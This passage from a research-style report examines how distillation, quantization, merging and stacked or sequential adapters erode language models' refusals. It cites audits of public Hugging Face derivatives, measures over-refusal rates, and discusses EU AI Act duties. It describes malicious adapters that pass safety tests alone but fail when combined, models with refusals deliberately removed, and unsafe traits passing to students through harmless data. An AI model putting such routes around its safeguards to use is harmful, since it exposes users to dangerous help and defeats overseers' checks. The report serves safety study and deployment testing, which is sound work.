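The 17.63-point rise for Llama with plain text on both sides looks less dependable. Under two other versions of the distillation loss, the plain-text student stayed at about 12.5%, almost exactly where it started, while the chat-trained student still reached about 26.5%.

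The main tests may also understate the damage from plain-text training, because they used the chat layout. When the researchers sent the SORRY-Bench requests as plain text, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 40.99% of them, compared with 19.92% for the original. The Llama and Qwen students showed the same pattern.

In the chat-trained Gemma, the refusal direction turned by about 58 degrees, far more than in any of the quantized models Kadadekar examined. After plain-text training, it turned by about eight degrees. However, the researchers located this direction by comparing harmful requests with Dolly prompts. The students had trained on Dolly, so part of the turn may reflect what they learned about those prompts rather than a change in refusal.

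### When the data contain refusals

Adding refusals to the training data can make a student model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three chat models safer in languages other than English by training them on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages absent from the training data.

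| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of the test prompts, yet every student trained on all its replies became less safe. Repeated runs confirmed this for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's change was too small to distinguish from chance. The students also lost between 4.6 and 7.8 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, so testing their reasoning would have given some warning.

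The most likely cause is the teacher's more elaborate replies. An automated grader classed 57.2% of the teacher's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" cases, which engaged with a sensitive subject while staying harmless. A capable model can discuss a dangerous topic without giving harmful help, but a smaller student may learn to begin the discussion without learning where to stop. This would fit the earlier evidence that refusals depend heavily on a reply's first few words.

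Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start, though Gemma still got worse. The simple set was smaller, so less training might explain part of the difference, but it can't explain why Llama and Qwen improved on their original scores. Their mathematics scores did not recover.

Some of Qwen's loss of safety came with better language skills. Before training, 87% of its replies to Swahili prompts were irrelevant or unintelligible. After training, that share fell by roughly ten points, and the share of unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. Better language skills may also explain the earlier Portuguese result.

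Other attempts to distil refusals have gone better. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that the researchers had altered to refuse nearly everything, including harmless instructions. It reports that the students learned the teacher's safety behaviour without its over-refusal. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that safety data from a different model family sometimes made students safer, by 25.3% in one case, but consistently lowered their reasoning scores.

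Choosing the safest available teacher doesn't reliably produce a safe student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared seven teachers and six students, using training data in which the teacher reasoned about safety before refusing. Some of the safer teachers were ineffective with some students.

### The DeepSeek-R1 models

The best-known public example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, along with six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The smaller models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

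Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, concluded that distilling reasoning in this way generally weakened safety. But they noted that the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students came from base models that had no instruction training. These students had few trained refusals to lose, so comparing them with Alibaba's chat versions can't show that distillation removed any.

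The 70-billion-parameter student is a better test, because DeepSeek built it from a Llama chat model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared this student with Llama 3.3 70B, which they identify as its starting point. The table gives the share of harmful requests or conversations that led to unsafe output.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-distilled 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) |
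|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies and regulations | 47.1% | 54.0% | 48.4% |
| Cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% | 92.6% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 29.6% | 56.8% | 50.4% |
| Targeted phishing | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |

The student was less safe than the original Llama on all four tests. On two of them it was also less safe than R1, so simply copying R1 can't explain the whole change. The student fully or partly refused 5.2% of harmless requests, compared with 3.2% for Llama, so it had not become more willing to answer everything. It also became better at social engineering, with its average score in simulated phishing conversations rising from 1.61 to 1.96 out of 5.

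Learning to reason before answering may be part of the cause. Zhou and colleagues observed that Llama usually refused at once, whereas the R1 models refused only if their reasoning included a safety concern and concluded that the request was unsafe. Distillation may have moved the decision to refuse away from the opening words, which Llama's refusal training had mainly affected. Nobody has tested this directly on the 70-billion-parameter student.

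Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, found that in Chinese the same student's refusals of risky questions rose from 52.5% to 55.1% and its harmful replies fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. They suggest that Llama had been trained on little Chinese text and that the distillation data made up for this. However, the student's accuracy at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions fell from 87.4% to 82.6%.

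Across all six students, average refusals fell by 1.3 points and harmful replies fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. Zhang, Lei and colleagues describe this as a general decline in safety because the students also gave fewer responsible explanations and recognised risks less well, although the fall in harmful replies is an improvement.

The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students refused 59.4% and 62.9% of the risky questions, close to the roughly 64% that Alibaba's chat versions refused. If the students did start from base models, as Li and colleagues report, they must have learned much of this refusal behavior from R1's outputs or from their pretraining. Distillation can apparently pass on refusals as well as weaken them.

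Distillation can't pass on a filter that runs outside the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service add an external risk-control system like DeepSeek's. Models distilled from R1 need one too. *COSMO-RL* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter distilled model gave harmful replies to 21.8% of HarmBench requests and 62.0% of StrongREJECT requests.

### Traits that pass through harmless text

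A student can also inherit a teacher's lack of refusals from harmless text. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to different degrees. They had each version answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, trained students from the same model family on the answers, and tested the students with 100 harmful requests.

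They measured how much of the weakness passed on as

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

where each rate is harmful compliance and the control student learned from the unaltered teacher. The weakest Qwen teacher complied with 92% of requests and its student with 60%. The original teacher's rate was 4% and the control student's 6%, so τ = 54/88, or about 0.61. The weakest Llama teacher complied with 97% and its student with 33%, which gives 0.32.

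Milder weakening of the teacher had little effect on the Llama student, which complied with only 5% of requests when its teacher complied with 45%. When the teacher complied with 94%, the student complied with 25%. The Qwen student's compliance rose more steadily with its teacher's, from 12% when the teacher complied with 23% to 25% when the teacher complied with 59%.

The control students complied with 2% and 6% of requests, hardly more than the original models, so training on a same-family teacher's harmless answers did little damage by itself. Budathoki and colleagues trained their students on about 30 times as many examples, counting repeats, and included Dolly's reference answers in the data. Either difference could explain why their students lost more of their refusals.

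It is still unclear how the trait passes from teacher to student. A teacher that rarely refuses may write blunter answers with fewer warnings, and its student could learn that style without any hidden signal. König and colleagues also lack a control in which they alter the teacher in a way unrelated to refusal, so their experiment can't show that the student inherited the loss of refusals in particular. Earlier work suggests that the effect may disappear when teacher and student come from very different base models.

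Similar transfer occurs in agents, models that act by calling software tools. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that filtering the training data did not stop unsafe behaviour from passing to students. In one setting, unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 points. In another setting, where the tool calls ran, it was 20 points higher than in a control student trained on data in the same format, though results varied widely between training runs.

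The agent student's skills barely changed. Its MMLU score fell from 68.4% to 65.7%, its GSM8K score rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, and its ARC-Easy score stayed at 82.3%. Neither a capability test nor a search of the training data for harmful content would have revealed the problem.

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 small image, audio and language models and found that when students came to resemble their teachers substantially, they often matched the teachers' mistakes more than their correct answers. The study didn't cover refusals, and its language models were tiny, so the pattern may not hold for chat models. König and colleagues measured only one round of distillation and leave open whether the loss grows when a student becomes the next teacher.

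## What happens when models or adapters are combined?

When engineers merge models or stack adapters, they add together weight changes that other people trained, often without knowing what data those people used. Even if each part passed its own safety tests, those tests didn't cover the combined model that users get.

### Adding up weight changes

Let θ₀ be the weights of the starting model and θᵢ the weights of a version fine-tuned for task i. Engineers call the difference, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, a task vector. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, give the general form of a merge as

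θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ f(τᵢ)

where λᵢ sets how much of each change goes into the merge. In the simplest method, task arithmetic, f leaves the differences as they are. Averaging two models is the case where both λs are ½. A method called TIES drops small changes and, where two models push a weight in opposite directions, keeps only one direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

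Stacked adapters add up in the same way. For one weight matrix W₀ and two LoRA adapters, the result is

W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the adapters. An engineer who stacks two adapters normally applies both at full strength, whereas averaging two models halves each change.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a model's refusal margin on a harmful request (its refusal score minus its compliance score) is the sum of two weights, 1.5 and 0.5. A medical adapter lowers the first weight by 1.2, and a house-style adapter lowers the second by 1.3.

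| Toy model | First weight | Second weight | Margin | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Medical adapter only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 69% |
| House-style adapter only | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Both adapters stacked | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Average of the two adapted models | 0.9 | −0.15 | 0.75 | 68% |

If the model always picks the higher-scoring response, it refuses in every row except the stacked one, where the margin falls below zero. The two adapters change different weights, so a check for overlap would not detect the problem.

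In a real model the weight changes add exactly, but their effects on behaviour don't. Suppose that two adapters, with weight changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, shift the margin m by a and b when an engineer loads them separately. With both loaded, the margin is approximately

m(θ₀) + a + b + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

where H describes how the slope of the margin changes as the weights move. Tests of single adapters can reveal a and b. They can't reveal the last term, which may make the combination safer or less safe than the simple sum. Most safety tests don't report a and b either, because a refusal rate doesn't show how close the model came to complying.

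### Which models and adapters fit together

Merging works only between close relatives. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary, so two networks trained from scratch may do the same job with their units in different orders. Averaging them blends units that have nothing to do with each other. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint keep its order and usually stay near it. If E is a model's error on some task, then for two models θ₁ and θ₂

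E(average) − ½[E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where K is a cap on how sharply the error can curve. The closer the two models, the less the average can lose.

This limit applies to each behaviour separately, with its own K. In the routing study by Guo, Chen and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning made refusals much more sensitive than science answers to weight changes near the output. If that pattern is general, two models could be close enough to ensure that a merge preserves their skills, but too far apart to ensure that it preserves their refusals. But the formula only sets a ceiling, so it doesn't predict that refusals will be lost.

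Adapters need a closer match to the base model than whole models do, because an adapter contains only the differences from one particular version of it. If an engineer loads an adapter onto another version with matrices of the same shape, the software may raise no error. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) found public adapters with this mismatch, and others whose weight changes were close to zero. Two of the four candidate adapters for Mistral 7B failed the audit. For Llama 3.1 8B, including faulty adapters raised the apparent interference between adapters by about ten percentage points.

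Adapters that had passed the audit also interfered with one another. Naively merging four of them lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 10.5 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 18.3 on HumanEval, a coding test. Task arithmetic at half strength restored the scores to about their original levels. Aharon and colleagues report skills but not refusals, so the audit can't show how the mismatched adapters affected safety. A team that adjusts the strengths until the skills recover could therefore mistake that recovery for proof that the merge is sound.

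### Merges of whole models

Early research on the safety of merging concentrated on models with poor safeguards. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that merging such a model with well-behaved ones could make the result unsafe. Accidental loss is a harder problem when every model in the merge looks acceptable.

Some of those merges keep their safeguards. As a control, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, fine-tuned several chat models on five harmless datasets, including Alpaca, Dolly and GSM8K. They then merged each model's fine-tuned versions in all ten possible pairs and sent the merged models plain harmful requests from AdvBench. Compliance stayed near zero, and was 0.0% for both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

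This is a good result, since fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly had weakened Llama 2's refusals in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. But AdvBench is a fairly easy test. The chat models that Budathoki and colleagues tested complied with harmful requests far more often on SORRY-Bench, so the merged models might also have done worse on that benchmark.

Ma and colleagues found that the outcome depended on which model received the adapter. They added a harmless mathematics adapter to three chat models at five strengths, using four merging methods, and tested each merge on 400 harmful requests. They counted a reply as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. They also added a coding adapter and an Alpaca adapter to Qwen.

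| Starting model | Adapter | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 48% | 51% to 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 17% | As low as 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 20% | As low as 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Coding | 20% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 20% | 28% |

Ma and colleagues traced most of the apparent improvements in Llama and Qwen to requests for copyrighted text, which the judges had scored unreliably. The four-point rise for the coding adapter could be chance, but the eight-point rise for Alpaca is probably real. The Alpaca adapter would have passed a geometric check, since only 3.4% of its weight change lay in directions that the researchers had linked to refusal.

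The choice of merging method made little difference, at most 3.5 points. This is not very surprising, because adding one adapter to the model it came from is ordinary fine-tuning at adjustable strength. These merges therefore show what each adapter does, but very little about how two adapters interact.

### Mixing a chat model with its base version

Engineers sometimes merge a chat model with the base model it was made from. Post-training tends to make models overconfident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found that mixing some of the base weights back in made the models' confidence match their accuracy better, and sometimes raised accuracy too. But the base model has had no refusal training, so merging also weakens the safeguards.

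Their mildest mixture was 90% chat model and 10% base model, and the table compares it with the two original models. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. MATH is a set of competition problems, and the table uses only the hardest ones.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B base | Gemma chat | Gemma 90% chat | Qwen2.5 7B base | Qwen chat | Qwen 90% chat |
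|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (toxicity safety) | 43.2 | 86.4 | 58.2 | 60.3 | 82.8 | 58.1 |
| WMDP | 56.2 | 56.4 | 58.3 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 62.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4 | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| IFEval | 19.4 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 29.4 | 71.4 | 56.8 |
| MATH | 16.3 | 55.8 | 55.1 | 22.6 | 49.0 | 35.8 |

The Gemma mixture lost 28 points of toxicity safety, while its scores on the three capability tests either rose or fell by less than one point, so a team could easily approve it based on those tests. Qwen lost 25 points of toxicity safety, but it also lost about 15 points on following instructions and 13 on mathematics. A reasonably broad set of capability tests would have revealed a problem with Qwen, although MMLU-Pro alone would have shown an improvement.

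Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed in Gemma and rose by about four points in Qwen. Large changes would have been surprising, because both parent models already had the knowledge.

The toxicity result may not reflect refusals. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a measure of generated toxicity, but the testing software they used normally runs it as a yes-or-no question about whether a statement is hateful. Gemma scored 43.2 or 43.3 as a base model and in every mixture up to half and half, as it would if it gave the same answer every time. The mixtures may therefore have become worse at recognising hate speech, rather than more willing to write it on request.

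Merging can add new risk, even though anyone can already download the base model. Hu and colleagues argue that it adds none because a merge can be no less safe than the base model, but several of the Qwen mixtures scored about two points below the base model on ToxiGen. More importantly, a misuser would get much more out of a mixture, since the Gemma base model scores 19.4 on following instructions and the 90% mixture scores 76.2. The base model is also the wrong comparison for ordinary customers, who would never have used it.

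### When refusal survives and judgment doesn't

A merge can also keep a model's refusals and lose another safeguard. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Gemma 3 1B to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests even when users disguised them. They then merged the two versions in four ways, giving each version equal influence. One of these was SLERP, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

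| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Harm graded correctly | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged by SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged by DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

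Every merged model still refused almost as reliably as before but could barely grade harm any more. The merged models scored below the roughly 25% that random guessing among four grades would get, so they probably often failed to give a grade at all. Choudhary and colleagues interpret this as a loss of harm recognition, but a model might still recognise harm and refuse where it used to grade. Either way, a company could no longer rely on such a model to screen requests for another model.

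The two sets of weight changes were almost at right angles, so they didn't cancel out. But refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far in each layer, and had used 262,000 examples compared with about 9,000 for grading. Choudhary and colleagues reran the experiment with 9,000 examples of each kind. In three of the four merges, refusals then fell to between 58.8% and 69.2%, and grading stayed at or below 10.5%. In the fourth, which combined DARE with TIES, refusals dropped to 29.2%, about the original model's rate, and grading recovered to 20.0%.

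These results come from one very small model, but they suggest that the larger change tends to determine the merged model's behaviour, which in this case favoured refusal. Merging a lightly safety-trained model with a heavily trained specialist might weaken refusal instead, though nobody has tested this. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that merging fine-tuned models with their earlier versions can also restore refusals.

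### Stacked adapters

There is little direct evidence that people lose safeguards by stacking harmless adapters. The arithmetic makes it plausible, and Ding's *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that adapters that pass safety tests individually can fail when combined. But those adapters came from a malicious source, and the paper doesn't show how often this happens by chance. To find out, a study would need to take many pairs of independently trained public adapters and measure refusals with each adapter alone and with both.

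This kind of testing takes a lot of work because there are so many combinations. With n adapters that can each be on or off, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, so ten adapters give 1,023. If an engineer can also set each active adapter to any of five strengths, the number rises to about 60 million.

Testing only the 45 pairs wouldn't be enough. Suppose three adapters each lower a refusal margin of 2 by 0.8. Any two leave a margin of 0.4, so every pair passes, but all three together take it to −0.4. A team that offers a fixed product can avoid the problem by testing the one combination it ships, but a service that lets customers choose their own adapters has no single combination to test.

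### Losses over successive rounds

The nearest thing to evidence on stacking adapters comes from models that researchers fine-tuned several times in a row. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained one adapter for each of three harmless tasks: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They added each adapter to the model before training the next, so the final weights were the original weights plus three adapters. This differs from ordinary stacking, where each adapter is trained without the others.

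The experiment covered all six orders of the three tasks, with 5,000 examples per task. After each round, the models were tested on 240 harmful requests. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates for Llama 3 8B.

| Order of tasks | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 5.8% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
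| Summaries, code, science | 5.8% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 5.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 5.8% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

Every order left the model less safe than before, with an average final rate of 33.5%. The average rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral 7B and from 2.1% to 8.5% for Gemma 2 9B. Llama became much better at its new work, with its code completion score rising from 7.3 to about 53.

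The losses accumulated unevenly. Averaged over the six orders, Llama's harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 23.2%, then 29.7%, then 33.5%, so most of the increase came in the first round. Mistral's average fell slightly in the last round. Harmful compliance also fell at some steps in individual orders, and several of the smaller changes are within the margin of error for 240 requests.

The order of training made a large difference. The science questions raised compliance by 4.6 points when they came first, but by 12.9 and 21.7 points when they came last. Narrow refusal margins could explain this, since the earlier rounds may have brought the model closer to complying. They can't explain the code task, which raised compliance by 24.6 points when it came first and lowered it when it came last. How a round of training affects refusals seems to depend on how earlier rounds changed the model.

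Some of the change would have looked like progress to a team trying to reduce over-refusal. On one test, Llama's over-refusal rate fell from 72.4% to an average of 12.3% after three rounds.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report much steeper losses in *SafeAnchor*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, and later added finance and science. Their safety score averages truthfulness, freedom from social bias, and refusals of 200 harmful requests.

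| | Before | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Points lost in the round | n/a | 13.1 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 10.9 | 7.8 |

After the first three rounds, the model's MMLU score had fallen only from 46.1 to 44.8, and its average on the new tasks had risen from 38.2 to 62.7. Mistral 7B was similar, with its safety score falling from 88.7 to 39.2 and its MMLU score from 56.3 to 54.9. The order of the three tasks hardly mattered, since Llama's final safety score was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six possible orders.

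The loss of refusals can't account for all of this decline. When an average of three scores falls from 91.4 to 43.6, the scores have lost 143 points in total, and refusals can account for at most 100 of them. The scores for truthfulness and freedom from bias must therefore have fallen by at least 43 points combined, and by nearly 100 after five rounds. It is odd for a model to become so much worse at answering questions about common misconceptions and stereotypes while its general exam score hardly changes.

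The study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado is the better guide to refusals because it measures them separately. Both studies found that safety was lower after three rounds than after one, at least on average. Their results differ on whether the second and third rounds do more damage than the first, and on how much the order matters. Final rates for Llama 3 ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% on the same three datasets, so a team that retrains its model in a new order can't rely on the safety results from the old order.

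## Which deployments are exposed, and what harm could follow?

Researchers made most of the damaged models described so far for their own studies. Finding out how many people use such models requires testing the models that companies and hobbyists share.

### Audits of public derivatives

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested 12 publicly available models from Hugging Face that are related to two small chat models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B. The safety score covers harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and instructions hidden in other text. The general score combines the MMLU exam with a set of hard reasoning problems. The table shows the change from the original chat model in points out of 100, where negative numbers are worse.

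| Model | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: Meta's base model | −17.47 | +3.51 | −13.49 |
| Llama: Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.16 | −0.77 | −12.49 |
| Llama: Instruct-v2-FC | −5.65 | −1.69 | −11.99 |
| Llama: code-instruct | −3.05 | +12.59 | −12.37 |
| Llama: CyberXP_Agent | −1.98 | +10.31 | −9.86 |
| Llama: refusals removed on purpose | −1.92 | −1.96 | −1.88 |
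| Llama: APIGen-FC | −1.09 | −0.89 | −8.74 |
| Llama: Vikhr-Instruct | +6.19 | −0.54 | −5.38 |
| Qwen: Sushi-Coder | −13.45 | −9.01 | −16.86 |
| Qwen: trained on harmful data | −2.66 | −18.62 | −5.87 |
| Qwen: DynaGuard | +0.46 | −23.04 | −13.62 |
| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.47 | −29.65 | −0.63 |

The eight Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety on average, and the four Qwen models gained 0.7. But the Llama average depends heavily on two models. One is Meta's base model, which never had the chat model's refusal training and so couldn't have lost it. The other, Aegis-SFT-DPO, scored so close to the base model that its maker may have started from that model. If we exclude those two and the model whose refusals somebody removed on purpose, the other five lost 1.1 points on average.

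The deliberately altered Llama model's safety score fell by only 1.92 points. Either the attempt to remove its safeguards mostly failed, or the score is not very sensitive to refusals. If the score is insensitive, the small losses elsewhere in the table are less reassuring than they look.

On these scores, none of the 12 models lost much safety while keeping its general ability. Three lost more than ten points on safety, but each of them also lost at least 12 points on general ability. A maker who tested only the new task could still have missed the problem. Sushi-Coder's maker presumably cared most about code, and neither of the general tests measures programming.

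All four Qwen derivatives accepted fewer harmless requests, by an average of 20.1 points. Qwen3-1.7B-FC had both the largest safety gain in the audit and the largest rise in over-refusal, so it probably became more reluctant to answer requests of any kind. Han and Takahashi found that neither a model's stated task nor the safety notes on its page reliably indicated how it would score, so an organisation could not have relied on these descriptions to choose among such models.

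### Medical models

Two other studies compared medical models with the general models they came from and reached different conclusions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models by putting each in charge of a simulated hospital robot and giving it 270 harmful instructions, such as to give one patient another's medication. A language model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

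Fourteen of the 72 were medical models with a general counterpart. Seven broke the principles less often than their counterparts, and the average violation rate was 3.4 points lower. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). However, the test is designed to detect a consistent shift in one direction, so it can miss large changes that cancel out. The UltraMedical models became safer, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models became less safe. Google's MedGemma became less safe in its 4-billion-parameter version but safer in its 27-billion-parameter version.

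Many of these models also refused few requests to begin with. Five of the six medical families included models built on Llama, and the Llama models in the study had an average violation rate of 80.7%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *JMedEthicBench* that two medical models gave clearly less safe replies than the models they were derived from. On a scale from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and its medical derivative, II-Medical-8B, scored 4.50. The 32-billion-parameter base model and its medical derivative scored 6.40 and 4.85, respectively. The same developer made both medical models, so the two results are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

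The test was also harder than a list of plain requests, because the user in each three-turn Japanese conversation began innocently and gradually pushed towards something harmful. Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the third. The II-Medical results therefore show weaker resistance to pressure, but the models may not answer more plain harmful requests. Medical models as a group also did poorly on Japan's medical licensing exam, so part of the decline may reflect a general loss of capability.

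### How common is the problem?

These studies show that public derivatives can become safer or less safe, but they can't show what share have lost refusals. Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, kept about 1,300 after a keyword search and had a language model grade their documentation. They then picked a varied set by hand from the best documented. Developers who document their models carefully may also train them carefully, which would make the sample look safer than derivatives in general. The sample also includes deliberately unsafe models, which biases it in the opposite direction.

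Even a random sample of 12 models would be too small to estimate prevalence well. If 22% of all derivatives were hidden-danger cases, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.78¹² ≈ 5%. Finding none would therefore not rule out a share of around one in five.

The audits also missed much of what people use. They concentrated on fine-tuned models, although people also download large numbers of quantized ones. They couldn't include models that companies fine-tune and keep private. Counting models also doesn't measure how many people use them, since one popular derivative can reach more people than thousands of obscure ones.

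### Hosted and self-run models

The same loss of refusals is more dangerous in some deployments than in others. Let c be the harmful-compliance rate and f the share of harmful answers that a filter blocks. The share of harmful requests that get an answer through to the user is then

c × (1 − f)

The insurance company's model in the earlier example went from complying with 2% of harmful requests to complying with 40%. The table shows how many harmful answers would reach users per 1,000 harmful requests, with and without a filter that blocks 90% of harmful answers.

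| Deployment | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 400 |
| Filter that blocks 90% | 2 | 40 |

The filter prevents most of the harm, but the number of harmful answers still rises twentyfold. The calculation assumes that the filter works equally well before and after the model changes. The filter could do worse afterward if the model starts answering questions on subjects the filter doesn't cover. For example, a filter designed to catch weapons questions might let through dangerous medical advice.

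Toh and Jain list measures that a company hosting a model can take besides filtering, including monitoring use, limiting how much each customer can send, cutting off abusers, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model. Whoever released the model can't do any of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. If a hosted model stops refusing harmful requests, the company can repair it for everyone, whereas each operator of a downloaded model has to discover and fix the fault separately.

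When a host quantizes its model to save money and this weakens the model's refusals, all its customers are affected at once. Hosted models may also refuse more harmful requests to begin with, so the damage could remove more refusals. In the hospital-robot study, the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, though the proprietary figure may reflect filters as well as trained refusals.

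Organisations that run models themselves can add filters and keep logs, but they have to know they need them. A small clinic that downloads a quantized medical model may not have anyone on staff who could check whether the model has lost its safeguards.

Fine-tuning services fall between these two arrangements. The customer chooses the training data, but the company that owns the model trains and hosts the result, so it can test the model before making it available. Those tests won't necessarily catch lost safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions, and the resulting model complied with 31.8% of harmful requests. Services may have become stricter since, but customers should still ask which harmful requests the service tests after training and whether a model that fails can go live.

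### Who has to test a modified model?

A deployer might expect a model card, the page that describes a model, to show whether anyone has tested the model since its last change. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had some safety information, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

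The safety information was often too vague to act on. Many model cards included a warning that the model might produce harmful content, but no explanation of how it was tested or when its safeguards failed. Cards also rarely listed which other models had shaped a model through distillation or synthetic data, so a deployer can't tell which model's refusals to compare it with. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

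The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Most fine-tuning falls below that threshold.

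A rough calculation shows how far these modifications fall below the threshold. Training compute is approximately 6 × weights × tokens, so if the number of weights stays the same, only the number of tokens matters. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at 5 trillion. The adapter run that raised Llama 3.1's harmful compliance to 44.8% processed 25,000 examples. At 200 tokens each, that is 5 million tokens, a millionth of the threshold. Simple quantization and merging involve no training, so they cannot reach it.

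But compute is only a rule of thumb. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals increases systemic risk, even if this took little compute. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how to read the Act.

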